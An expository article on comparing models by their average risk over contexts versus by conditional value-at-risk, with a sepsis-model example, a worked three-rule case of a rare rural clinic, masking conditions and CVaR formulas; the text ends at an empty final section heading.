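# Averaging risk over contexts: how it can hide harm in rare contexts, and what conditional value-at-risk changes

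## Contexts, hypotheses and the averaging of risk

Averaging risk over contexts is a common way to compare models, policies or decision rules that must work in more than one context. An evaluator estimates each candidate's loss in each context, weights the contexts by how much they count, and prefers the candidate with the lowest weighted average. Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which he set out in full in 1950, includes a version of this comparison. Machine-learning researchers also use it when they train one model for many hospitals, cameras or groups of people. An average can hide a severe failure in a context with little weight, so the ranking can change under conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages only over the worst contexts.

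Screening for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is an everyday example. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates a score for each patient every fifteen minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated its second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 92% of the time at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 82% of the time at the University of Michigan. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU).

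Such gaps are familiar in medicine. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, list some of the causes: laboratories use different methods to collect specimens and different batches of chemicals, and populations differ in diet, environment and genes. Any of these differences can change how a patient's measurements relate to the true diagnosis.

A few terms make the comparison exact. A *context* is a situation, group, domain or kind of input in which people use a model; each health system is one here. A *hypothesis* is any of the models, policies or decision rules under comparison. The *context risk* of a hypothesis h in a context c is usually its expected loss there:

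R(h, c) = E[ loss(h(X), Y) ], with the patient data X and the true outcome Y drawn from context c.

Lower risk is better throughout. A hypothesis's *risk profile* is the list of its risks in all contexts. If we define the sepsis model's risk as the chance that it puts a random pair of patients in the wrong order, its risk profile over Michigan, OHSU, Emory and MetroHealth is (0.18, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08).

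The *context weights*, Q, are a probability distribution over the contexts, and Q(c) is context c's share of the total weight. An *aggregator*, or risk functional, is a rule that turns a risk profile and Q into one number. The weighted average is the most familiar aggregator.

### Within contexts, then across them

An evaluator therefore goes from individual losses to a ranking in two steps, first combining the patients' losses within each context into one context risk, then combining the context risks into one score. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, build classifiers on the same two-step structure. They apply a risk measure to the errors in each group, treat the results as a random variable over the groups, and apply a second measure, which they also call an aggregator, to that variable. If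 the aggregator is the expectation, the score is the sum of the group risks, each multiplied by the group's weight.

Their framework lets the two steps differ. An engineer could measure risk within each group by its worst errors and then take a plain mean across groups, or do the reverse. Below, the context risk is always an expected loss, so only the step across contexts changes. Expected loss hides how losses are distributed within a context. A hospital where every patient suffers a loss of 10 has the same context risk as one where one patient in ten suffers a loss of 100 and the rest suffer none, so swapping one hospital for the other doesn't change the result of any aggregator.

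When both steps are means, they can be combined into a single mean. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, note that the average error over domains equals the error on a single large domain that mixes them all. An evaluator who wants only the average can pool the patients in the proportions given by Q and ignore which hospital each came from, but needs that information to find the worst hospital.

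### Dominance and aggregators

An aggregator assigns each hypothesis a number, so it ranks any two hypotheses, either one above the other or as tied. Pareto dominance is a more cautious comparison. One hypothesis dominates another if it is no worse in any context and better in at least one.

Manski (2019) observes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that almost everyone accepts that a decision-maker should drop dominated options. Wald called dominated decision rules inadmissible and eliminated them before applying any further criterion. Manski and Tetenov (2023) report in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* that there is no consensus on how to choose among the remaining rules when each does better than the others in some state of the world.

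In the sepsis study, the second version of the model dominated the first, outperforming it at all four health systems on every measure that Wong and colleagues used. But each system tuned the second version on its own past patients before switching it on. The result therefore applies to the model combined with local tuning, and the study cannot show how an untuned copy would have done.

That verdict doesn't depend on how large the four hospital systems are, because dominance depends only on which contexts have positive weight. If we added a fifth system, however small, where the older version did better, the newer version would no longer dominate.

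Dominance also does not compare a loss in one context with a loss in another, whereas an aggregator normally does. In *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, Muandet (2022) considered learning rules that avoid such comparisons. These rules use only the order of the hypotheses within each environment, and their choice does not change when someone rescales the risks of one environment. They must also prefer a hypothesis that does strictly better in every environment. Muandet proved that, with three or more environments, the only internally consistent rule that meets these conditions minimises the risk in a single environment and ignores all the others. Averaging avoids this result because it violates the conditions by treating one unit of loss in Cleveland as equal to one unit in Michigan. That is often reasonable when the loss is a misdiagnosis in both places, but it is harder to defend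 when the contexts involve different kinds of harm.

### Three readings of the weights

Q is a probability distribution in the mathematical sense, but people mean different things by it.

On the **frequency** reading, Q(c) is how often context c comes up. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) uses Q this way, as a distribution that controls which learning problems a learner is likely to meet. In a face-recognition setting, for example, Q concentrates on face-recognition problems. Frequencies depend on what someone chooses to count. The table gives three sets of weights that one could calculate from the figures in Wong and colleagues.

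| Health system | Share of encounters in the study | Share of encounters per day | Share of sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| OHSU | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Emory | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

MetroHealth supplied almost half of the encounters, mostly because its data cover more than a year, while Emory's cover two months. Emory has by far the largest share of encounters per day. OHSU has the smallest share per day and the largest share of sepsis cases. An evaluator who cares about hospitals as institutions might prefer to weight each one at 0.25.

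On the **belief** reading, there is one true but unknown context, and Q(c) is someone's degree of confidence that it is c. This reading applies in Wald's theory when the decision-maker puts a subjective distribution on the possible states of the world. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, describe an engineer who trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will eventually use it. They doubt that the engineer should have to commit to one distribution. Following the statistician Peter Walley, they argue that equal weights do not express ignorance, because equal confidence is itself a precise judgement. They propose using a set of distributions instead. One model then counts as better than another only if its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in the set, so some pairs again go unranked.

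On the **moral weight** reading, Q(c) is how much the people in context c ought to count. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a population in which 90% of people belong to one group. A planner could give that group's error a weight of 0.9, to match its size, or 0.5, so that it does not overshadow the smaller group. Both are legitimate settings of the same parameter, and data on group sizes cannot show that either is mistaken.

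The "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment used by the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls, connects the belief and moral readings. In this thought experiment, which *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) takes up, people choose how to arrange society before they learn who they will be. Each group's weight then becomes the chance of belonging to that group, and a preference for fairness becomes an aversion to the risk of being in a bad one. If that aversion is unlimited, only the worst-off position matters, which is Rawls's view.

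The worst 2% of Q means one patient in fifty if Q represents frequencies, a one-in-fifty chance that everyone is in the bad context together if it represents beliefs, and a fiftieth of the total weight if it represents moral weights. Data can correct the frequencies, although a rare context may supply too few cases to measure its risk well. Beliefs can be unreasonable, but a single outcome seldom refutes them. If Q represents moral weights, a planner who has already raised the weight of a small group because it fares badly, and who then picks an aggregator that stresses the worst contexts, may have corrected for the same concern twice.

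### Average case and worst case in learning theory

Learning theory meets the question most directly in *domain generalisation*, the study of how to train a model in some domains so that it works in others it has not seen. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two standard formulations. In the present notation they are:

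- Average case: choose h to minimise E_Q[ R(h, c) ], the sum of Q(c) × R(h, c) over all contexts.
- Worst case: choose h to minimise the maximum of R(h, c) over all contexts.

Researchers first worked on the average-case version, then turned to the worst case because a model with a good average can do badly in many domains. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an average error of 0.25 could mean that a model makes no errors in three quarters of the domains and is always wrong in the rest. Eastwood and colleagues wrote that predictors with good average performance "provably lack robustness", while *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), in a nearly identical passage, says only that they "can lack robustness". The weaker wording is safer, since a model with a low average error may also do well in every domain.

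The worst-case formulation also has problems. A learner sees data from a limited number of domains, and unless we restrict how domains can differ, those data do not bound the risk in a new domain. Eastwood and colleagues add that optimising for the worst domain tends to produce overly cautious models that guard against improbable outcomes.

They also point out that a maximum over every conceivable domain includes domains that never occur. They therefore use the essential supremum, the smallest upper bound on the risk that holds with probability one under Q. With a finite list of contexts, this is the highest risk among those with positive weight, and *worst-case aggregator* will have that meaning from here on. Like dominance, it uses Q only to decide which contexts count, so a context with a weight of one in a million affects it as much as one with a weight of one half.

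Statisticians have older names for both criteria. Minimising the average is minimising Bayes risk, and minimising the maximum is the minimax criterion. Manski and Tetenov recount that Wald studied Bayes risk for a decision-maker who has a probability distribution over the states of the world, and suggested minimax for one who has none.

### The running example

The comparisons that follow use an invented example in which three diagnostic rules, h1, h2 and h3, are candidates for use in two contexts. The common context, with weight 0.98, might be a group of large city hospitals, and the rare one, with weight 0.02, a remote rural clinic. Each entry is a context risk, measured in a unit of harm per patient that means the same in both contexts.

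| Hypothesis | Risk in the common context (Q = 0.98) | Risk in the rare context (Q = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 40 |
| h2 | 2 | 5 |
| h3 | 3 | 5 |

Hypothesis h2 dominates h3 because it has lower risk in the common context and equal risk in the rare one. (The condition in Muandet would not apply to this pair, because it requires a strict advantage in every environment.) Neither h1 nor h2 dominates the other, because h1 has lower risk in the common context and h2 has lower risk in the rare one. The same holds for h1 and h3.

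These verdicts would hold for any weights above zero, and would still hold if a change of units made every rare-context risk ten times as large. A different list of contexts could change them. Adding a third context in which h3 did better than h2 would end h2's dominance over h3, and leaving out the rural clinic would make h1 dominate both of the other rules.

When the clinic is on the list, switching from h1 to h2 adds 1 unit of risk for patients in the common context and removes 35 units for patients in the rare one. Neither hypothesis dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the weights and the aggregator.

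## How an average can favour a hypothesis that fails badly in a rare context

With the weights in the running example, h1 has the lowest average risk, at 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.78, compared with 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 2.06 for h2. An evaluator who minimises the average will therefore choose h1, although its risk at the rural clinic is eight times h2's. The clinic contributes 0.80 of h1's 1.78, but after weighting, h1's small advantage in the common context is still larger than its disadvantage at the clinic.

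### The masking condition

Suppose that one hypothesis has a risk lower by δ in the common contexts and higher by Δ in rare contexts with total weight q. Its mean risk minus its rival's is

qΔ − (1 − q)δ,

so it has the lower average exactly when qΔ < (1 − q)δ, or equivalently when q < δ/(δ + Δ). For h1 against h2, δ is 1 and Δ is 35. The weighted loss is 0.02 × 35 = 0.70 and the weighted gain is 0.98. The two hypotheses tie at q = 1/36, or about 2.8%, and above that h2 has the lower average. With more than two contexts the same condition holds if δ and Δ are the weighted average gain and loss over the contexts on each side.

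The order of the averages depends only on differences in risk between the rules, so raising every rule's risk at the clinic by 1,000 would not change it. The table shows what happens when the clinic's weight changes. Its last column gives the clinic risk at which h1 would tie with h2 if all the other risks stayed the same.

| Weight of the rare context | Mean risk of h1 | Mean risk of h2 | Clinic risk at which h1 ties |
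|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 2.00 | 1,004 |
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 2.03 | 104 |
| 0.02 | 1.78 | 2.06 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 2.15 | 24 |

The last column has no upper limit. However severe a finite loss in the rare context is, the average will favour the hypothesis that causes it if that context has a small enough positive weight.

*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) compares two simple classifiers whose ranking by average accuracy depends on how much weight each group gets. The first minimises average loss and is right for 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority. The second is trained to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worse, and is right for 83% and 82%. The first is 14 points better in the majority and 24 points worse in the minority, so it has the higher average accuracy if the minority is less than 14/38, or about 37%, of the population. Słowik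 and Bottou weight the groups equally, which gives averages of 77.5% for the first classifier and 82.5% for the second. If the minority were a tenth of the population, the averages would be 93.1% and 82.9%.

The masking condition also applies when an auditor compares a system with a fixed limit τ, which is equivalent to a rival whose risk is τ in every context. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) considers an AI system that passes if its average failure rate is below τ. If the system fails at rate p_G in a subgroup of weight m, and at a rate p₀ below the limit elsewhere, its average stays below τ whenever m < (τ − p₀)/(p_G − p₀). In deVadoss's simulations, the limit was 5%, the subgroup failed 15% of the time and the remaining cases failed 2% of the time. Any subgroup smaller than about 23% of cases could therefore fail at three times the limit without pushing the average over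 it. With a subgroup of 1%, an audit of 400 cases passed the system with probability 0.85, and an audit of 1,600 cases passed it almost every time, because the larger audit measures the average more precisely and the average is below the limit.

### A lemma for equal gains and losses

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, prove a special case in a lemma titled "Expectation can ignore a hard preference region". They want one language model to serve users who prefer different balances of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. A user states the balance in the prompt, for instance 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and the model should adjust its answer to match. Lee, Cho and Park call each balance a preference. Each preference is a context here, and the distribution from which they draw preferences during training corresponds to Q. They measure performance by the return, which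 is the expected reward when each objective has the weight the user asked for. A higher return is better, so risk is the return with its sign reversed.

The lemma divides the preferences into a region A and a hard region B, where B has weight ε. A "robust" policy earns u in A and v in B, with v no greater than u. A second policy earns Δ more than that in A and Δ less in B. To prove the lemma, Lee and colleagues subtract one expected return from the other:

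(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ.

The second policy therefore has the higher average whenever ε is below one half. Its lowest return is v − Δ, while the robust policy's is v, so anyone who judges by the worst preference will choose the robust policy. Only this last step needs the assumption that v is no greater than u, which ensures that both policies do worst in B.

When gains and losses are equal, the average favours the hypothesis that does better in whichever region has more than half the weight. A region with 49% of the weight would be outweighed just as a region with 2% would. The clinic's patients in the running example have 35 times as much at stake per person, so they need only 1/36 of the weight to change the result.

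The lemma assumes that both policies exist, and doesn't show how often training leads to such a choice. Lee and colleagues also prove that if one policy comes close to the best achievable return for every preference, it is close to optimal under both the average and the worst case, so the conflict between the two nearly disappears. Masking therefore requires a trade-off, in which doing better in one context means doing worse in another.

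### What a low average guarantees

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a proof that if a hypothesis minimises average risk and every group has positive weight, any hypothesis with a different risk profile is worse in at least one group. Otherwise it would be better in some group and no worse in any, so its average risk would be lower. So however badly h1 does at the clinic, any available rule that does better there does worse for the city patients.

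An average also limits the harm in a rare context, provided that no risk is negative. A set of contexts with weight q contributes q times its own mean risk to the overall mean, and the other contexts contribute at least zero. Hence

mean risk in the set ≤ overall mean ÷ q.

For h1 this gives 1.78 ÷ 0.02 = 89, while the actual clinic risk is 40. The bound is loose because it treats all of the 1.78 as if it came from the clinic, when 0.98 comes from the common context. For h2 the bound is 103 and the actual risk is 5. Dividing both averages by the same q always preserves their order, so the bounds rank the two rules wrongly at the clinic. For error rates, which cannot exceed 1, the bound is often useless. For example, an average error of 3% is compatible with a 100% error rate in a group that makes up 2% of cases.

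*ReCIRC* (2026), which concerns methods for keeping a model's expected loss near a chosen level, gives a more general bound. A group's expected loss is at most the chosen level plus an overall error term multiplied by P(G)^(−1/p), where P(G) is the group's share of cases and a higher p makes the error term more sensitive to large errors. For a group with share q, this multiplier is 1/q at p = 1, as above, and 1/√q at p = 2. In the running example, the corresponding bound at p = 2 uses the average of the squared risks. For h1 it is √(32.98 ÷ 0.02), or about 40.6, very close to the actual risk of 40. But an evaluator cannot calculate the average of the squares from the ordinary average, so using this tighter bound requires more information.

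### Unreported, outweighed and unmeasured harm

One way an average can hide harm is that an evaluator measures the risk in the rare context but publishes only the average. A rule with a risk of 1.78 in both contexts has the same mean as h1, so a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell them apart. Publishing the risk profile would solve this problem, but according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), standard industry leaderboards rarely break their results down by group.

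Publishing a harm doesn't change the ranking, though, if better results elsewhere outweigh it in the average. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that decides which intensive-care alarms to suppress, with a statistical guarantee that the overall risk stays within a budget. With a budget of 5%, the risk was 7.5% (16 of 213) for recordings without a usable pulse signal and 2.9% (180 of 6,133) for recordings with all their signals. Recordings without a usable pulse signal made up 6% of evaluations, and their risk exceeded the budget in two of the three runs. The guarantee still held, because it covered only the overall risk, which met the budget in all three. The counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the risk without a usable pulse signal was higher in every run at both budgets tested.

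An evaluator cannot report or weigh a harm that nobody has measured. The alarm dataset did not identify patients, hospitals or device manufacturers, so the researchers could not check whether the failures were concentrated in one hospital. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for the presence of unrecognised subsets in medical data, and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones, so poor performance on small subsets may do disproportionate harm. A random audit may not reveal that poor performance. In deVadoss's example, an audit of 400 cases would contain about four from the 1% subgroup, too few to certify the system for that subgroup even if it worked acceptably there.

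Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, suggested a partial remedy while discussing nuclear reactor safety. Analysts could add an "other" category for scenarios they had not thought of, and use the available evidence to give it a probability. This gives some weight to unknown contexts, but analysts still have to estimate how bad those contexts would be.

### Representation disparity and shrinking groups

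Machine-learning researchers described this problem before the current work on language models. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) divided training examples into "typical" and "rare" scenarios and argued that many applications need high accuracy on both. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term *representation disparity* for low overall risk combined with high risk for a small group. Its examples include speech recognisers that make many errors on minority accents.

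In the same year, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) aimed for "uniform performance", meaning low loss over almost all inputs, in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) modelled the data as a mixture of two unknown subpopulations and noted that the usual approach does little to protect a subpopulation with a small share. All three works deal with groups that the engineer cannot identify, so they address unmeasured harm as well as outweighed harm.

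Hashimoto and colleagues also showed that the weights can change in response to the harm. In their model, users who suffer higher losses are more likely to leave, and the engineer retrains the system on those who remain. In one example, there are two equal groups, one at −1 and the other at +1. The system must choose a single number, and each user's loss is the squared distance from it. Choosing 0 gives both groups the same loss, but this fair solution is unstable at the rate of leaving they assumed. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the choice that minimises average loss moves towards it, its members leave less often, and the imbalance can grow.

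The same thing could happen in the running example. If half of the clinic's patients went elsewhere because of h1's errors, the clinic's weight would fall to about 1%. The average risk of h1 would drop from 1.78 to 1.39 even though it had not improved for anyone. h2 would then have the lower average only if h1's clinic risk rose above 103, instead of 54.

### The objection that an average only trades off

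A defender of averaging can reply that, if the loss scale is right, averaging weighs harm at the clinic against harm elsewhere without hiding either. Among 1,000 patients, switching from h1 to h2 would reduce total harm to the 20 at the clinic by 700 units and increase total harm to the other 980 by 980 units. If a loss of 40 understates how bad the clinic's outcomes are, the evaluator should correct it, and any figure above 54 would make h2 the better choice.

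Decision theory gives this reply some support. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, recount the expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, anyone whose preferences among uncertain outcomes satisfy certain axioms of rationality must rank those outcomes by the expected value of some utility function. An evaluator with a special aversion to disasters would therefore build it into the utility function and could go on averaging. The theorem best fits the belief reading of Q, in which one decision-maker is unsure which context is the true one. On the frequency reading, the losses and gains go to different people, and the theorem alone doesn't determine how to weigh one person's harm against another's.

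Słowik and Bottou also show that when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one), a model that minimises the worst group's risk also minimises an average under some set of group weights. For the non-convex losses of deep learning, they prove only that the model is a stationary point of such an average (a point where the slope is zero), which need not be a minimum. An engineer who switches to a worst-case method may therefore, in effect, be choosing a different Q, but its weights depend on how the models perform and need not match how often each group occurs.

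The objection answers the charge that an average hides harms when it only outweighs them. If everyone can see the risk profile, the severities and the weights, choosing h1 conceals nothing, and the remaining dispute is whether the trade-off is right. But the objection does not answer the complaint about unreported harm, because a single average does not show the values that went into it. It also does not help with unmeasured harm, because nobody can assign the correct severity to a failure they have not observed.

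The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick rejected defining risk as "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss. They wanted analysts to present the whole curve of probabilities and damages. This would show harm that an average hides, but would leave open how to choose between two curves. Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, argued that managers care more about the particular case in front of them than about the average over all similar cases. He proposed modifying the expected-value approach with conditional expectations, so that decision-makers could explicitly weigh extreme events against costs.

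## Conditional value-at-risk over contexts and when it reverses the ordering

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a conditional expectation of the general kind that Haimes proposed. An evaluator chooses a tail share α and averages a hypothesis's risk over its worst contexts, which together make up α of the Q-weight. In the running example, this reverses the order of h1 and h2. h1 has the lower mean risk, 1.78 against 2.06, but at α = 0.05 its CVaR is 16.6, against 3.2 for h2.

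### Splitting the context at the cut-off

To calculate CVaR, sort the contexts from the highest risk to the lowest, r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ …, and write q₁, q₂, … for their weights. Each hypothesis has its own order, because different hypotheses can fail in different places. Add up the weights from the top of the list until the total reaches α, and let k be the context where this happens. Then

CVaR_α = [ q₁r₁ + … + qₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁ + (α − q₁ − … − qₖ₋₁) rₖ ] ÷ α.

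The last term splits context k, counting only as much of it as the tail still needs. The rural clinic fills 0.02 of a tail of 0.05, so the other 0.03 comes from the common context:

- h1: (0.02 × 40 + 0.03 × 1) ÷ 0.05 = 16.6
- h2: (0.02 × 5 + 0.03 × 2) ÷ 0.05 = 3.2

Nobody has to decide which city patients make up the 0.03, because the calculation gives every part of a context the same risk.

*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) explains that the split matters because whole contexts seldom add up to exactly α. Without it, an evaluator could average over the contexts with risk strictly above the cut-off, or over those at or above it. For h1 at α = 0.05, the cut-off is a risk of 1. Averaging strictly above it gives 40 and covers only 2% of the weight, while including contexts at the cut-off gives 1.78 and covers all of the weight. For h2,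 the two averages are 5 and 2.06. Neither average describes the worst 5%, and the choice between them reverses the ordering, since h2 has the lower average when contexts at the cut-off are excluded and h1 has the lower average when they are included.

Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR is a weighted average of the cut-off risk and the mean risk above it. For h1, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 40 = 16.6. The definition in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (2001) includes the whole context at the cut-off and then subtracts the surplus. For h1, the amount before subtraction is 1.78 ÷ 0.05 = 35.6 and the surplus is 0.95 × 1 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the result is again 16.6.

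Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, but some authors use it for the unsplit averages. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) note in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that most definitions agree for continuous losses but can differ when the distribution has jumps. A finite list of contexts always produces jumps, so an evaluator who borrows financial software should check which definition it uses. Rockafellar and Uryasev also label the tail differently, writing a tail share of 0.05 as a confidence level of 0.95.

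### The minimisation formula

CVaR is also the answer to a small optimisation problem. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) proved this for continuous losses in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, and their 2002 paper extended it to distributions with jumps. In the present notation,

CVaR_α(h) = min over t of { t + E_Q[(R(h, c) − t)₊] ÷ α },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number t acts as a threshold, and the expectation counts only the risk above it.

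Raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also reduces the excess in every context whose risk is above t, which lowers the second term by P(R > t) ÷ α times that amount, where P(R > t) is the weight of those contexts. The sum of the two terms therefore falls while those contexts hold more than α of the weight and rises once they hold less. At the minimum, at most α of the weight lies above t and at least α lies at or above it. Such a t is a quantile, meaning that the hypothesis's risk is at most t in contexts that hold at least 1 − α of the weight.

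For h1 at α = 0.05, the expression is 35.6 at t = 0 and falls to its minimum of 16.6 at t = 1, so the best threshold is the risk in the common context. It then rises to 17.2 at t = 2 and 40 at t = 40. When α is exactly 0.02, every t from 1 to 40 gives the same value, 40, so the quantile is not unique, but CVaR still is.

The formula lets an engineer search for the hypothesis and the threshold together. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising over both at once finds a hypothesis with the lowest CVaR, so the engineer doesn't need to work out each candidate's worst contexts first. If the losses are convex in the hypothesis, the joint problem is also convex. If the losses and constraints are linear and the list of contexts is finite, it becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

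Rockafellar and Uryasev also use the formula to explain why CVaR is more stable than the quantile. CVaR is the formula's minimum value and the quantile is the point that attains it, and in optimisation the minimum value usually changes more smoothly than that point. As α falls past 0.02, h1's quantile jumps from 1 to 40, whereas its CVaR rises continuously to 40.

### Reweighting the contexts

A third form of CVaR describes it as a worst case over different weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write it for a dataset of n examples, where no example can receive a weight above 1/(αn). For contexts it becomes

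CVaR_α(h) = max over w of Σ w(c) R(h, c),

where the new weights w(c) add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and Q(c)/α. CVaR is thus the highest mean risk under any reweighting that multiplies no context's weight by more than 1/α.

At α = 0.05, reweighting can increase a context's weight at most twentyfold. The worst reweighting for h1 raises the clinic's weight from 2% to 40% and leaves 60% for the common context, which gives a CVaR of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 1 = 16.6. The same weights are the worst for h2, so comparing these two rules by CVaR is the same as comparing their means with the clinic weighted at 40%.

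CVaR can rank rules in an order that averaging cannot reproduce with any Q. Take two contexts of equal weight and three rules with risk profiles (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). At α = 0.5 their CVaRs are 10, 10 and 6, so the third rule is best. Under any fixed weights, at least one of the other two rules has a mean risk of 5 or less, so the third rule is never best. CVaR ranks it first because it averages each rule's risk under the reweighting that is worst for that rule.

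Duchi and Namkoong interpret the permitted reweightings as subpopulations. A reweighting respects the cap exactly when the reweighted population could make up a share of at least α of the original. If Q is read as the frequencies of contexts, and cases within a context are interchangeable, CVaR is the mean risk of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least α of all cases. It is also an upper bound on the mean risk after any future shift in which no context becomes more than 1/α times as common. A context with zero weight stays at zero under any cap, so CVaR offers no protection against a context that the evaluator left off the list.

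Because of the cap, CVaR moves from the average risk to the worst case as α falls. At α = 1 no weight can increase, so CVaR is the mean. Once α is no larger than the weight of a hypothesis's worst context, all the weight can go to that context, and CVaR equals the highest risk. Duchi and Namkoong tracked how the best choice changes between these extremes in a problem where a learner must choose one point for several groups with different centres, with a loss based on squared distance. At α = 1 the best point is the weighted mean of the centres. As α approaches zero, it approaches the point that minimises the greatest distance to any centre. With 90% of people in a group centred at −1 and 10% in one centred at +1, the best point would move from −0.8 to 0. The learner doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, because CVaR here applies to individual losses.

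### The switching level

For any α of at least 0.02, the tail of each rule contains the whole clinic and part of the common context. Their CVaRs are

h1: 1 + 0.78/α and h2: 2 + 0.06/α.

These are equal when 0.72/α = 1, so the switching level is α = 0.72. Below it h2 has the lower CVaR, and above it h1 does.

| Tail share α | CVaR of h1 | CVaR of h2 | CVaR of h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 40 | 5 | 5 |
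| 0.05 | 16.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.50 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 3.08 |
| 0.72 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 3.06 |
| 1 (the mean) | 1.78 | 2.06 | 3.04 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev listed 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the levels commonly used in finance, which correspond to tail shares of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. These tail shares are all far below 0.72, so an evaluator who used any of them would choose h2. Even h3, which h2 dominates, has a lower CVaR than h1 at every tail share below 0.37.

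The switching level is related to the masking condition. Suppose, as before, that one hypothesis is better by δ in the common context and worse by Δ in a rare context of weight q, and that both hypotheses do worst in the rare one. Then

switching level = q(δ + Δ)/δ,

or 0.02 × 36 = 0.72 in the example. This is below 1 exactly when q < δ/(δ + Δ), which is the masking condition. Whenever an average masks harm in this way, some tail share is therefore small enough to reverse the order.

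How small α must be to reverse the ordering depends on how rare the context is. If the clinic had a weight of 0.1%, the ordering would switch at α = 0.036, so at α = 0.05 h1 would again have the lower CVaR, 1.78 against 2.06. These equal the ordinary means at a clinic weight of 2%, because CVaR at α = 0.05 can multiply a context's weight by at most twenty, which raises 0.1% to 2%. CVaR at α = 0.05 can therefore mask harm too, but only in a context one twentieth as common as one where the mean would mask it.

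With more than two contexts, the order can reverse more than once. Suppose three contexts have weights 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, and rule A has risks (10, 1, 1) while rule B has risks (8, 3, 0.5). B has the lower CVaR for tail shares α below 0.02 and above 0.42, and A has the lower CVaR in between. An evaluator who checked only the mean and the worst case would find B better on both and miss the middle range, where B's higher risk in the second context matters most. Plotting CVaR against α would show both reversals.

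### Why dropping the best contexts changes the order

The reversal between h1 and h2 might suggest that CVaR gives extra weight to severe harm, but the calculation shows a different cause. The total-risk difference between h1 and h2 has two parts:

- over all contexts: 0.02 × 35 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.28
- over the worst 5%: 0.02 × 35 − 0.03 × 1 = +0.67

The harm at the clinic contributes 0.70 to both lines, but h1's advantage in the common context falls from 0.98 to 0.03 because the tail includes only 0.03 of that context's weight. Dividing by α turns 0.67 into the CVaR difference of 13.4 but does not change the order. At the switching level, the tail includes 0.70 of the common context's weight, so h1's advantage there cancels the harm at the clinic.

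CVaR thus drops the best 1 − α of the weight and takes an ordinary average of the rest. If two hypotheses have no risk in the part it drops, the order cannot change. Suppose that risks are never negative and that each hypothesis has zero risk outside some set of contexts with weight α or less. Then its worst α contains all of its risk, and

CVaR_α = mean ÷ α.

Here, each hypothesis's CVaR is its mean divided by the same number, so CVaR ranks the two hypotheses exactly as the mean does, even if their bad contexts differ. The rankings also agree if both hypotheses have the same risk b, instead of zero, outside their bad contexts and at least b inside them.

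Suppose one rule causes a harm of 1,000 in 0.1% of contexts, another causes a harm of 20 in 5% of them, and neither causes harm elsewhere. Both means are 1, and both CVaRs at α = 0.05 are 20. An evaluator who considers the harm of 1,000 worse because it is catastrophic for those affected would need a smaller α, a loss scale that gives catastrophes a higher value, or another aggregator.

### Failures of equal severity

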